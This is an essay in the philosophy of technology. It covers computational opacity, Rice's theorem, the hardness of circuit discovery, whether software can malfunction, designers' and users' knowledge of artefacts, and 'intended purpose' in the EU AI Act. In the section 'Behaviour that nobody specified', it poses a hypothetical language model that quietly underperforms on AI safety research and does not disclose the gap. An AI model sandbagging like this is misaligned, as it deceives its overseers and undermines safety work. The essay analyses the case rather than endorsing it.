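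A thousand clerks, organised like Prony's, could share the billion multiplications and finish in about five weeks of eight-hour days. Premise 3 is therefore false for this computation, although the clerks would have checked only one word. But it is true for larger computations. If a model performs a trillion multiplications per word, the same clerks would need about 16,000 years of continuous work to check a 500-word answer. "Opaque in principle" here means that creatures with our lifespan and numbers could not do the checking, though a being that lived long enough could.

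Premise 2 is more doubtful. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time. Checking each addition would again take about 32 years, but this is unnecessary because a proof of a few lines covers every step at once. The proof shows that the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which here gives 500,000,000,500,000,000, so the program is transparent to anyone who knows the proof.

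Humphreys accepts something similar. His critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had compared an ordinary pendulum, whose mathematics is tractable, with a double pendulum, whose motion a computer has to calculate numerically. Humphreys replied that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians discovered functions that solved the double pendulum. The obstacle would then have been missing mathematics rather than human nature. Establishing that a system is essentially opaque therefore requires showing that no shortcut exists, as well as counting the steps.

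### What a complete check would reveal

If the thousand clerks finish and find every multiplication correct, they have confirmed only that the computer can multiply. A sheet might read 0.37 × −1.2 = −0.444, with nothing to show whether the number relates to grammar, chemistry or nothing in particular. The clerks would also approve the faulty factorial program, because the computer correctly executes the program's mistaken plus sign.

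Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists can find the temperature because they already have the concept and know how to calculate it from the motion of molecules. Researchers who study a neural network often don't know which concepts to look for. Mann and colleagues note that some networks respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people.

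Creel makes the same point about programs in general. Even if people could check every step, they might not understand how the steps interact to produce the result or how much each contributed. Following one path through a program doesn't help much with the others either, because one path may be simple, such as when an input immediately triggers an error message, while the rest are baffling. So the slowed-down computation shows that people could know the steps, but not that they would understand what the system is doing.

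### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can work out what every program does from its text. Let *P* be a property of the mapping that a program computes, such as "returns the factorial of every whole number". If some programs have *P* and some lack it, then no program can determine in a finite time, for every program text it is given, whether that program has *P*.

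The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result about the halting problem, which is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. If a program *H* could do this, we could write a program *D* that takes the text of a program, uses *H* to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, *D* would finish if and only if it didn't finish, which is impossible.

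Rice's theorem follows in a few steps.

1. Suppose a program *R* could test for *P*. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks *P*. (If it has *P*, use the property "not *P*" instead.)
2. Choose a program *Q* that has *P*.
3. To find out whether a program *M* finishes on input *i*, write a new program *N*. Given any input *x*, *N* first runs *M* on *i*, discards the result, and then runs *Q* on *x*.
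4. If *M* finishes on *i*, then *N* computes the same mapping as *Q* and has *P*. If *M* never finishes, *N* never produces an output and lacks *P*.
5. Applying *R* to *N* would therefore solve the halting problem, so *R* cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a general test for all programs, but not proofs about particular ones. It is easy to prove that a one-line program prints 7, and engineers have verified much larger programs. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that always finish and have finitely many possible inputs, because one could in principle try every input. A single pass through an ordinary layered network on a real computer is a calculation of this kind. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number with 237 digits, so trying them all would take far too much computing time.

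### The difficulty of finding circuits

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows with the size of the input. If the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, the problem has a polynomial method, and computers can often solve it in practice. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would also give one for every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this.

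Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied these ideas to the search for circuits. A circuit is a set of neurons in a network, and it is sufficient if it produces the network's output with all the other neurons switched off. Given a network, one input and a number *u*, their basic problem is to decide whether the network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one by trying every possible set can take far too long. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than eight million years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that always avoided such long searches would be a major and unexpected discovery.

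A circuit that must match the network on every possible input is harder still to find, because even checking a candidate means considering all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on researchers' test examples sometimes fail on others. They also ruled out several kinds of approximate solution under standard assumptions.

Limiting the problem to small circuits or shallow networks doesn't seem to help. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one number *k* stays small, because the work grows like 2ᵏ × *n*, where *n* is the size of the input. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, that is about a million steps. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding sufficient circuits is "W[1]-hard" with respect to circuit size, depth and several other quantities. Specialists take this as evidence that keeping those quantities small doesn't make the problem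 manageable in this way.

It is easy to find a sufficient circuit of any size, together with one neuron whose removal breaks it. If the whole network gives the right output and switching off all the neurons gives a wrong one, then as a researcher removes neurons in a fixed order, at least one removal must change the output from right to wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, she can find such a removal in a network of a million neurons with about twenty tests. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that a popular automatic method, which deletes one component at a time, is good at finding circuits of this kind but not the minimal ones that researchers want.

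Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate the gap in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network that has six components and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The first component copies *x*₂, the second and third copy *x*₁, the fourth and fifth compute *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ (1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0), and the sixth always gives 0. The network combines all six results with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so its output is always *x*₂.

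| Circuit | What removing components does |
|---|---|
| Components 1 to 5 | Removing component 1 breaks it, but others are superfluous |
| Components 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| Components 2 and 4 | Removing either or both breaks it |
| Component 1 | It is the smallest circuit that works |

Components 2 and 4 add *x*₁ and then cancel it, whereas component 1 copies *x*₂. Both circuits reproduce the network perfectly, but they suggest different explanations of how it works. A guarantee that a circuit is sufficient, or even minimal, doesn't determine which explanation to give.

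Hadad and colleagues also found circuits in real image-recognition networks that provably stay close to the full network's output throughout a continuous region of inputs. They used software that can prove statements about a network over such a region. Circuits that they found by sampling could stop agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input. As with Rice's theorem, a result about the general problem does not rule out proofs about particular systems.

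Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, reaches a similar conclusion about inputs. Two cases that differ only in one input but require different decisions are enough to show that a system needs that input. Showing that the system doesn't need it means ruling out every such pair, which Simas proves is in general as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Knowing the system's structure can make this easy. In one example, a classifier of handwritten digits reads sixteen blocks of an image. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test inputs, but it needed fifteen over all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could establish this without trying every input because the classifier was a decision tree, in which each end point covers a whole range of inputs.

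These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they aren't. Some of the assumptions behind such results have also become less secure. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, reported in October that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, takes exponential time. The new method takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps for *n* variables. For a thousand variables, the number of steps still has more than a hundred digits, so the result doesn't make NP-hard problems easy. But the hypothesis was a main reason for believing that W[1]-hard problems lack fast methods for small *k*, and that belief now has less support.

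### What money, access and teaching can remove

Mann and colleagues list eight sources of opacity and suggest remedies for each, shown in the middle column below. The last column indicates whether money, access or teaching would be enough.

| Source | Remedies | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Law, open-source software, reverse engineering, whistle-blowing | Yes, with access |
| Missing skills | Education, explanations suited to the audience | Yes, with teaching |
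| Missing tools | Developing them | Yes, where a tool is possible |
| Lack of computing power, time or money | More of these, or a less demanding method | Not for intractable problems |
| Dependence on other experts | Collaboration, trustworthy institutions | For a group, but rarely for one person |
| Lost knowledge | Documentation, reverse engineering, replacement | Usually |
| Complexity | Simpler design, simplified explanations | In part, since simplification leaves things out |
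| Representations foreign to people | Matching them to human concepts, or inventing new ones | Nobody knows yet |

Burrell, as quoted by DataEthics.eu, recommends a combination of audits, open-source alternatives, and education for the public and for programmers. These measures would greatly reduce the opacity caused by secrecy and lack of skill. If Google published its hand-crafted scoring curves along with a good course in statistics, many outsiders could understand the curves. Publishing DeepRank's weights would only put outsiders in the position Google's own engineers are in now.

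The kinds of opacity that would remain are not equally permanent. No discovery will produce the kind of general test that Rice ruled out. The difficulty of finding the smallest circuits depends on unproved assumptions, and on trained networks being no easier than the worst case. Better concepts may make foreign representations understandable, as the concept of temperature helped physicists understand a glass of water. Each person will depend on others for as long as building these systems takes more expertise than one person can acquire in a lifetime.

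Designers can avoid some of this opacity by building a different system. Simas advises them to preserve the structure that lets people check a system's dependence on its inputs, and Google keeps most of its signals hand-crafted for a similar reason. Such a system may work less well, which is presumably why Google also uses DeepRank.

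## What designers can know about the systems they build

People usually assume that whoever made a thing knows what it is. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) defends a philosophical version of this assumption by contrasting artefacts with substances such as gold. Everyone could be wrong about the nature of gold, because it doesn't depend on what people think, but Thomasson argues that the makers of cups can't be wrong about cups in this way.

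She argues that an object is a cup only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make one. A potter whose clay flies off the wheel hasn't made a cup, but one who produces a hollow cylinder with a gap in its base may have made a bad one. To intend to make a cup, the maker needs a substantive idea of what a cup is, and it must largely match that of some earlier cup-makers, if there were any. Somebody who says she is making a "whitzool", but can explain only that a whitzool is "one of these", isn't yet making any kind of thing. So wherever there is a cup, somebody had an idea of cups that it mostly fits, and that idea can't be massively mistaken.

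Thomasson herself describes the limits of this privilege. Everyday kinds of artefact change over time (keys used to be metal, and many hotels now hand out plastic cards), so makers have authority only over the things of their own time and tradition. People also can't be certain that they are the makers. The philosopher James Nelson imagined that pencils might turn out to be devices that aliens use to watch us. Thomasson replies that in that case the aliens made them, and people only thought they had.

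Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, doubts that makers have even this much authority. Suppose Alexander Graham Bell meant his telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, and everyone later used it to talk over long distances. If Bell's intention settles what a telephone is, every telephone is a hearing aid. Simon Evnine, who also bases artefacts on their makers' intentions, would answer that the later users created a second kind of artefact, also called a telephone. This preserves makers' authority by counting some users as makers.

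It doesn't help with Koslicki's other main case. Someone makes the first amulet to keep evil spirits away, and everybody who copies or wears one does so for the same reason, but there are no evil spirits. Koslicki thinks the maker and the users are all mistaken about what they have, which might simply be jewellery. The maker arguably knows what an amulet is supposed to do, but she doesn't know whether it works, and she can't find out by consulting her own intentions.

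Maarten Franssen's definition of malfunction, which Floridi and colleagues quote, leads to a similar objection, although he wasn't answering Thomasson. On this definition, calling something a malfunctioning corkscrew means that some of its features give anyone who wants to pull a cork a reason not to use it. Whether it has such features depends on the corkscrew and on what people want from it, and the maker has no special authority about either.

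Verdejo, in *Against artifactual epistemic privilege*, disputes the inference from having a concept to knowing about the things it applies to. Many philosophers of mind, following Tyler Burge, hold that a person's concepts depend partly on her surroundings, including other people. A junior programmer can therefore intend to build an encrypted message service, and succeed by assembling components that experts wrote, while being quite wrong about what makes encryption secure. Verdejo concludes that the claim of privileged knowledge is either false or explains nothing. The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that all building is like this. He writes that it requires "black boxes all the way down", meaning processes that the builder relies on but did not design.

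These objections leave makers with some special knowledge. A designer knows what she was trying to make and what she would count as success, because she decided those things herself. Koslicki explains Thomasson's view of inventors by comparing them to parents, who can't be wrong about the name they give their child. But a designer who knows what she intended may know little about what the system does in use.

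### Whether software can malfunction

Makers might seem to know software more completely than anything else they make, because a program's behaviour seems to follow entirely from text that somebody wrote. A potter, in contrast, can't control every grain of clay. Floridi and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, software doesn't malfunction, because if the hardware is sound, any failure results from an error in the design or specification.

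They distinguish two kinds of malfunction:

- *Dysfunction*: an object dysfunctions if and only if it is less reliable or less effective at its function than one may justifiably expect of objects of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, and an old windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective.
- *Misfunction*: an object misfunctions if and only if using it produces a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and normal objects of its type don't produce that effect. One example is a film camera that takes perfectly good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

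A type of artefact misfunctions if its members typically have a side effect that is a reason not to use them, and a comparable type with the same function could avoid it. For example, one model of oven scorched kitchen floors because it lacked a heat shield. Petrol cars produce fumes, which are also a reason not to use them, so Franssen's definition doesn't easily explain why a polluting car isn't malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues say the difference is whether the harm is avoidable. They expect the judgement about petrol cars to change as clean vehicles become available at a similar cost.

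A type can't dysfunction, because dysfunction means falling short of one's own type. If every pen of some model writes badly, each pen performs as well as one can expect of that model, and the fault is in the design. With pens there is still plenty of room for dysfunction, since factories turn out some bad ones and good ones wear out. With software, Floridi and colleagues argue, there is none:

1. A copy of a program dysfunctions only if it does its job worse than one may expect of copies of that program.
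2. All copies carry out the same design, so on sound hardware they all do the same thing.
3. Therefore no copy does its job worse than the others. If one seems to, the hardware is at fault.
4. If every copy fails to do what people wanted, the design is at fault.

In one of their examples, a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but writes code that adds them. They hold that one should judge each copy of the program against *x* + *y*, which it computes correctly. A faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) does not change the argument, because a compiler is also software that somebody designed.

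Floridi and colleagues argue that software can misfunction only in a comparative sense. A word processor misfunctions as a type, for example, if it restarts whenever the user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, and a rival program doesn't. They attribute even this to errors of design or specification. In 2008 a patch for the game *EVE Online* included a file called boot.ini, a name the operating system already used for its start-up instructions, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the patch contained the same mistake, so Floridi and colleagues trace the failure to the engineers. They accept that their view contradicts Millikan, who thinks that anything with a function can be defective.

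Much of this argument depends on the standard used. If the standard for each copy is what its own code computes, no copy can fall short. The more substantial claim is that every software failure results from something a designer decided and is therefore responsible for.

De Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute that claim in *Can't Software Malfunction?* and reject two assumptions behind it. One is *complete control*, the idea that an engineer determines everything a machine does by writing its software. The other is *self-containedness*, the idea that the software is a complete unit in itself. Software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many people and processes now come between the engineer and the running program. As a result, they argue, software can perform differently on different occasions, often badly, without any hardware failure or design error.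 Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short notice about the paper, adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it.

The first criticism mainly affects whether it is fair to blame the engineer, since an error that nobody can find may still be an error of design. The second threatens the argument itself, because step 2 assumes that only the design and the hardware affect what a copy does. Neither criticism implies that designers can't decide what software is for. In a later paper, listed on PhilPeople's *Jeroen de Haas* page, De Haas defends an intention account of software functions.

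### The factorial of 13

The factorial program that Floridi and colleagues print is a good test of this dispute, because even the correct version, with the multiplication sign in place, gives wrong answers for large enough inputs. It stores its result as a type of number that the programming language C calls a *long*. A 32-bit *long* can take 2³² = 4,294,967,296 values, half of them negative, and the largest is 2,147,483,647. The factorial of 12 fits, but the factorial of 13 is too big. The result usually wraps round, which here means that the program returns 6,227,020,800 − 4,294,967,296 = 1,932,053,504. With 64 bits, this overflow first happens at the factorial of 21.

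| Input | Factorial | Result with 32 bits | Result with 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 479,001,600 | Right | Right |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | 1,932,053,504 | Right |
| 20 | 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 | −2,102,132,736 | Right |
| 21 | 51,090,942,171,709,440,000 | −1,195,114,496 | −4,249,290,049,419,214,848 |

A negative factorial is obviously wrong, but a host who wants to know how many ways thirteen guests can sit along a table gets a believable answer that is less than a third of the correct number.

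By Floridi and colleagues' principles, this is a design error. Their specification is to compute the factorial of an integer, with no upper limit, but the programmer chose a number type too small to hold the larger results. Every copy compiled in the same way gives the same wrong answer. If the specification had covered only the numbers from 0 to 12, there would have been no error.

This answer is too broad, because it implies that every factorial program is badly designed. Every computer has finite memory, so no program can return the factorial of every whole number. The specification also covers negative integers, which have no factorial. Given −1, the program calls itself with −2, then −3 and so on, never reaching 0, where it would stop. Normally it crashes when it runs out of memory. The specification needed limits on the size and sign of the input, which nobody had stated.

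De Haas and Houkes's criticism suggests a different answer. C requires a *long* to have at least 32 bits and leaves the exact size to the compiler. Compilers usually give it 32 bits on Windows and 64 bits on 64-bit Linux. The same source code therefore gives the wrong answer for 13 under Windows and the right one under Linux, possibly on the same laptop. The hardware works correctly, and both compilers follow the rules of the language.

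Floridi and colleagues could reply that the two compiled versions are different types of software, because at one point they identify a type with a program compiled for a particular kind of machine. But they also count packages of one program for different machines as copies of a single type. On that reading, the Windows copy is dysfunctional by their definition, because it is less reliable than one may expect of its type.

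The disagreement arises partly because people think of a program in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that programmers have to reason about a program as something abstract, apart from any machine, but that it is of little practical use until it runs on one. The abstract procedure is correct for every whole number from 0 upwards, while the running program is correct only up to 12 or 20.

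"Design error" seems a fair description for a program this small, because the programmer could have looked up the size of a *long* and made the program reject inputs too large for it. The term is less informative for large programs, where it may mean only that somebody wrote, chose or left out something that later contributed to a failure.

### Proof against a specification

A designer can try to prove what a program does with every input. She needs an exact specification and a proof that the program meets it, and a computer can then check each step of the proof. For example, she could prove that the 32-bit factorial program returns the correct factorial for every whole number from 0 to 12. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof concerns one particular program.

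Such proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. A language model could do some of that work, since the computer's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

A designer can rely on a checked proof without understanding or even reading it, but she does have to read the statement it proves. Suppose a proof shows that certain test programs built from a library (code that other programs reuse) can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Suppose also that these test programs are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. The proof is much stronger than a test result because it covers inputs that nobody thought to try. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other programs that people might build from the library.

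It also doesn't show that the outputs are right. The factorial program with the mistaken plus sign can run without any memory error and still return 11 for the factorial of 4. A proof of full correctness would expose that mistake, but only if somebody had first correctly specified what a factorial is. The proof would also depend on assumptions about the compiler and the chip. For example, a proof that assumes a 64-bit *long* doesn't apply on Windows, where a *long* has 32 bits and can't hold the factorial of 13.

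A designer still needs judgement after proving that a program meets its specification. She no longer has to worry about thousands of lines of code, but she has to decide whether the much shorter specification expresses what she wants and whether its assumptions hold where people will use the program.

### Code the designer did not write

Designers can also accept code that nobody on their team has written or closely read. Suppose the creator of a program with 500,000 lines of code wants it rewritten in another programming language, Rust, and one engineer supervises a language model that does the job in ten days. Someone who read the original code day and night for those ten days would have less than two seconds for each line, and no time for the translation.

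The creator still counts as the maker on Thomasson's account, because it includes people who order a product under a detailed description. The creator also knows what the program is and what a new version has to do, which is the kind of knowledge Thomasson attributes to makers. But the creator can't tell from this knowledge alone whether any particular line of the new version is correct.

When a program is ported, the old version is an unusually good substitute for a specification. Anyone can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs. Rust's compiler also rejects many programs that could misuse memory, except in passages the programmer has marked as unsafe. With checks like these, a designer can learn a good deal about code that no one has read. But the comparison treats the old program's undiscovered bugs as correct behaviour, and it covers only the inputs tested.

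Symons (2014), in *Software intensive science*, argues that testing has a special weakness with software because programs contain so many conditional steps ("if this, do that"). Thirty independent conditions allow more than a billion different paths through a program. A computer that tested a million paths a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. With sixty conditions, it would need more than 36,000 years. Symons argues that people can't work out how errors are distributed in work that depends on software, though they generally can in other kinds of inquiry.

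Testers can estimate how reliable a program is without checking every path through it. If they draw 3,000 inputs at random from real use and the program handles them all correctly, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one use in 1,000. This holds only while people keep using the program in the same way. For example, a factorial program that fails for numbers above 12 could pass 3,000 tests based on the requests of a primary-school class that uses only smaller numbers, then fail when someone uses it to count the ways to seat thirteen guests.

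It is also harder to say whose error a fault is. If the new version has a fault that the old one lacked, the language model wrote it, the supervising engineer missed it and the creator accepted it. De Haas and Houkes mean something close to this when they say that many agents take part in making software. People can still hold the creator responsible, much as they do a newspaper's editor, but the creator may have known no more about the fault than anyone else did before it appeared.

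### Behaviour that nobody specified

Designers of a trained model may have no specification for a behaviour and no earlier program whose behaviour the model is supposed to match. In a hypothetical case, a company's staff notice that its new language model sometimes abandons working solutions when helping with AI safety research. The company gives the model two matched sets of coding tasks. The model completes 60 per cent of the tasks when the instructions describe the work as capabilities research and 40 per cent when they describe it as safety research. Its responses do not disclose the weaker performance. The company's previous model shows no such gap.

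Because the tasks are matched, the description of the work probably causes the difference, but it is much less clear why. Suppose the gap is widest on ethically doubtful tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, where an open refusal might have been right. Suppose also that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The company would then know when the behaviour developed and where it is strongest, but not what caused it.

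By Floridi and colleagues' definitions, no copy of this model dysfunctions, since all the copies have the same weights. The model arguably misfunctions as a type, because the drop is a reason not to use it for such research and a comparable model doesn't have it. Floridi and colleagues would then look for a design error. The company's staff chose the training data, the training tasks and the scoring, and something in that combination presumably produced the gap. One can call the combination a design error, but nobody can say what the company should have done differently until somebody finds the cause, whereas a programmer can find and correct the mistaken plus sign.

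The company has to measure the gap because it can't infer the gap from what it intended to build. Anyone with access to the model could run the matched tasks. But only someone with versions of the model from different stages of training could see that the gap grew, and outsiders rarely have those versions. Designers can also test a model's internal parts, which most customers can't do.

Designers know some things because they decided them, including what they want a product for, how they worded its specification and which training objective they chose. Those decisions may leave a lot open. The company in the example may never have decided whether its model should refuse some kinds of research. Designers have to find out how a product behaves, by proof where they can state a property exactly and otherwise by testing. A well-equipped outsider can know as much about its behavior as they do.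 Designers don't know what the product will do in situations that no proof or test covers, and they often don't know why a trained model behaves as it does even in situations they have tested.

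## How users come to know what a system is for

Users know what a program is for, even though hardly any of them have read its specification and most couldn't follow its code. Likewise, they know what a corkscrew is for without having studied steel. Houkes (2006), in *Knowledge of artefact functions*, argues that beliefs about a thing's physical make-up supply only part of this knowledge. Users find out what they can do with an artefact mainly through know-how, by learning to get results with it. They learn its proper function mainly from testimony, because societies leave it to designers to work out how people should use things and to tell them.

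Houkes thinks this gives knowledge of functions a normative side that ordinary descriptive knowledge lacks. Someone who learns from a designer what a hair dryer is for also learns how she ought to use it, and therefore what would be "improper" use, whereas learning that a stone weighs two kilos doesn't teach her what anyone ought to do with it.

Improper use can still be rational. Vermaas and Houkes call a use proper if it follows the designer's plan, and rational if the user has good reason to think it will achieve her goal. Soothing a baby with the drone of a hair dryer is improper, but one of the two philosophers reports that it works. Drying one's hair in the shower is both improper and irrational, and Vermaas and Houkes suggest that warranty clauses about improper use apply mainly to cases like that. Proper use can also turn out badly, because a designer's plan may be less effective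 or less safe than the designer believes. By these definitions, a woman who e-mails files to herself as a backup is probably using e-mail improperly but rationally.

Houkes (2008) argues in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* that even if nobody reads manuals, designers have many other ways to communicate a use plan, including advertisements that show people using a product's new features. The product's shape can also communicate part of the plan. People have learnt that buttons are for pressing and handles for holding, so a designer can add a button and expect users to press it. Similarly, users can recognise a magnifying glass beside an empty box on a screen as a search field, but only if they have seen the symbol before.

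### What a guest can learn by trial

Adam Morton, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on Houkes's 2006 paper, begins with a doubt. People seem to find out what a corkscrew is in perfectly ordinary ways: they read the package, ask in a shop, or try everything in the drawer until something grips the cork. Morton (2006), in *Finding the corkscrew*, reconstructs the argument that there is more to it:

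1. People know what a great many things are for, including corkscrews of very different shapes.
2. If they relied only on the usual empirical evidence, straightforward testimony and inference to the best explanation, they would know much less of this than they do.
3. So they must have another way of knowing it.
4. The best candidate is practical reasoning, the ability to sort out one's aims, think of actions that might achieve them and choose among these.

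In support of step 2 he imagines a guest who spends a weekend alone in a cabin whose owner is obsessed with modern design. Nothing has a label, and nothing looks like a can opener, a telephone or a bed. By the end of the weekend the guest has cooked, washed, shaved and slept, but has also broken bottles, spilled baked beans over the floor and spent a wretched first night after mistaking the bed for a freezer. On Monday the owner explains that what the guest took for an infuriating corkscrew is a holder for dental floss. The real corkscrew is the pair of toothbrushes, whose handles slide down the sides of the cork and whose brushes interlock and shake it upwards.

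The guest learns by trial and error what some of the objects can do. A knife with an odd notch opens cans, so opening cans is one of its possible functions, as it might be for a sharp stone. But an object used in the wrong way may work well enough to get someone through a weekend, so success doesn't establish what the object is for. Failure doesn't establish it either, because an object that pulls corks badly could be a bad corkscrew or a good floss holder, and the guest can't tell which.

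Morton thinks the guest could make some progress by considering all the objects together. Inventors have little reason to produce another mediocre bottle opener, so a strange object probably does something the others don't. If two objects seem to have the same function, the guest has probably mislabelled one of them. This reasoning is weak in the cabin, where almost everything is unfamiliar and there are few objects to compare. It is weaker still if some serve aesthetic purposes, since almost anything can make an interesting noise.

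He also asks whether Leonardo da Vinci, brought to a modern car repair shop, could work out what the tools are for. If Houkes is right, even a mechanical genius like Leonardo would need to know which jobs people now want done, and people normally learn this by living among those who do these jobs.

Morton does correct Houkes on one point. Houkes analysed knowing how to use something as knowing that certain actions lead to a goal and having the skills to perform them. But a person who has lost the use of her hands can still know how to use a can opener. Conversely, an acrobat can have the skill to cross a tightrope on a unicycle, and know that the unicycle will get her across, but have no idea how she does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that philosophers still disagree about whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge, but Morton's correction doesn't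 depend on the answer.

His verdict on Houkes is "a big yes and two small nos". He agrees that ascribing functions requires complex background knowledge, which people normally acquire as members of a society that uses many related artefacts. But he doesn't want to rule out acquiring it from a distance, as an archaeologist might. He also denies that people who know the rules of proper use must accept them, since gangsters know about guns and hackers know about computers. Similarly, a thief who diverts salaries through a payroll program may understand its proper function better than the clerks do.

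The cabin example supports step 2 less well than it first seems to. It shows how little trial and error can establish without testimony, but step 2 concerns what people could know with both. Once the owner says which object is the corkscrew, the guest believes him and the puzzle is solved. The example also shows that the guest must already know a lot to make use of what the owner says, such as that people like wine and that bottles have corks.

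The guest could also tell whether the corkscrew worked by seeing whether the cork came out. Many users of information systems can't tell so easily. The party host won't notice a wrong factorial if it is believable. A clerk can learn by trial how to make a payroll program print payslips, but not whether it deducts the right tax. For that, she has to check some of its results by other means or rely on somebody's word.

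### When a designer's word is enough

De Ridder thinks users can take a designer's word for a thing's proper function because he assumes that designers are generally competent, face sanctions if they aren't, and tend to tell the truth about what their products are for. The designer's word can reach users through a chain of other people, such as a salesperson, whoever wrote the label, or a sister who has just bought the same thing.

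De Ridder and Houkes seem to disagree about how this testimony relates to a user's own experience. De Ridder holds that once a user knows what the designer intended, her experience with the system adds nothing essential to her claim about what it ought to do. Houkes holds that experience gradually replaces the designer's word. People who are asked why they believe a new car will get them to work say that it was built for that, but if they have owned the car for five years, they say that it always has. The two views are compatible if Houkes is concerned with what a car will do, for which experience is the better evidence, and De Ridder with what its owner may demand of it, for which the designer's word is better.

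Experience can also go out of date. Houkes imagines a driver who trades in her old car for the same model with a catalytic converter and keeps filling it with leaded petrol, which clogs the converter. She is at fault if the maker told her to switch to unleaded, but not if she had no way of knowing. Carmakers change a model every few years, and the driver at least knows she has bought a new car. A company that runs its software online can change it overnight for everyone, so the user's experience may be of a version that no longer exists. On Houkes's view, the company then has a duty to announce any change that affects how people should use the software.

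A designer who tells customers that a program is for picking out good job applicants is claiming that the designer built it for that purpose, that it can pick them out, and that customers who follow the instructions will end up with good applicants. Even a designer who doesn't understand the program is a good source for the first claim. The other two need evidence, which for a trained model usually means tests on cases like the customer's own.

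When a designer has an undisclosed purpose, everything the user has been told may still be true. Suppose a search engine finds useful pages, but its ranking also contains the secret bonus for business partners. The searcher is right about what the engine is for and that it works. Her only mistake is to assume that every part of the ranking is there for her benefit, and she can't discover this through use, because a page lifted by the bonus looks like any other result. Designers can also keep quiet about something they know. Houkes mentions lawsuits over "light" cigarettes, in which the makers' responsibility to say that these are as harmful as other cigarettes has to be weighed against smokers' responsibility for their own health.

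De Ridder's assumption is about what designers tend to do, so neither case refutes it. But he expects sanctions to keep designers honest, and sanctions don't deter much when people are unlikely to discover the dishonesty. A user who learns that the designer earns money from a third party therefore has a reason to want evidence from someone other than the designer.

### "Intended purpose" in European law

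The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, legally requires some of this testimony. It places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

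This definition bases function on the designer's intention, but it counts only intentions that appear in what the provider has written or said. Houkes imposes a similar restriction when he discusses the weak glue that Spencer Silver produced while looking for a strong one. The glue failed under the first plan for it, but was a great success once another designer used it for removable notes. What Silver or anyone else privately hoped for doesn't matter, because users have access only to plans that somebody communicates. Likewise, a provider's secret purpose isn't part of its system's intended purpose under the Act. The definition protects users from a provider who later claims to have meant something else, but it doesn't help them discover motives the provider never mentioned.

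The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must make such a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must also supply instructions for use that include the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy and limitations (*Article 13*, European Commission). Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to follow those instructions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Improper use of a high-risk system can therefore break the law, while improper use of a hair dryer might only void the warranty.

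The instructions go to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities. If a bank scores loan applications with a high-risk system, the provider has to tell the bank what the system is for and how accurate it is. The applicant has the most to lose from a wrong score, but she isn't the deployer, so the instructions are not written for her.

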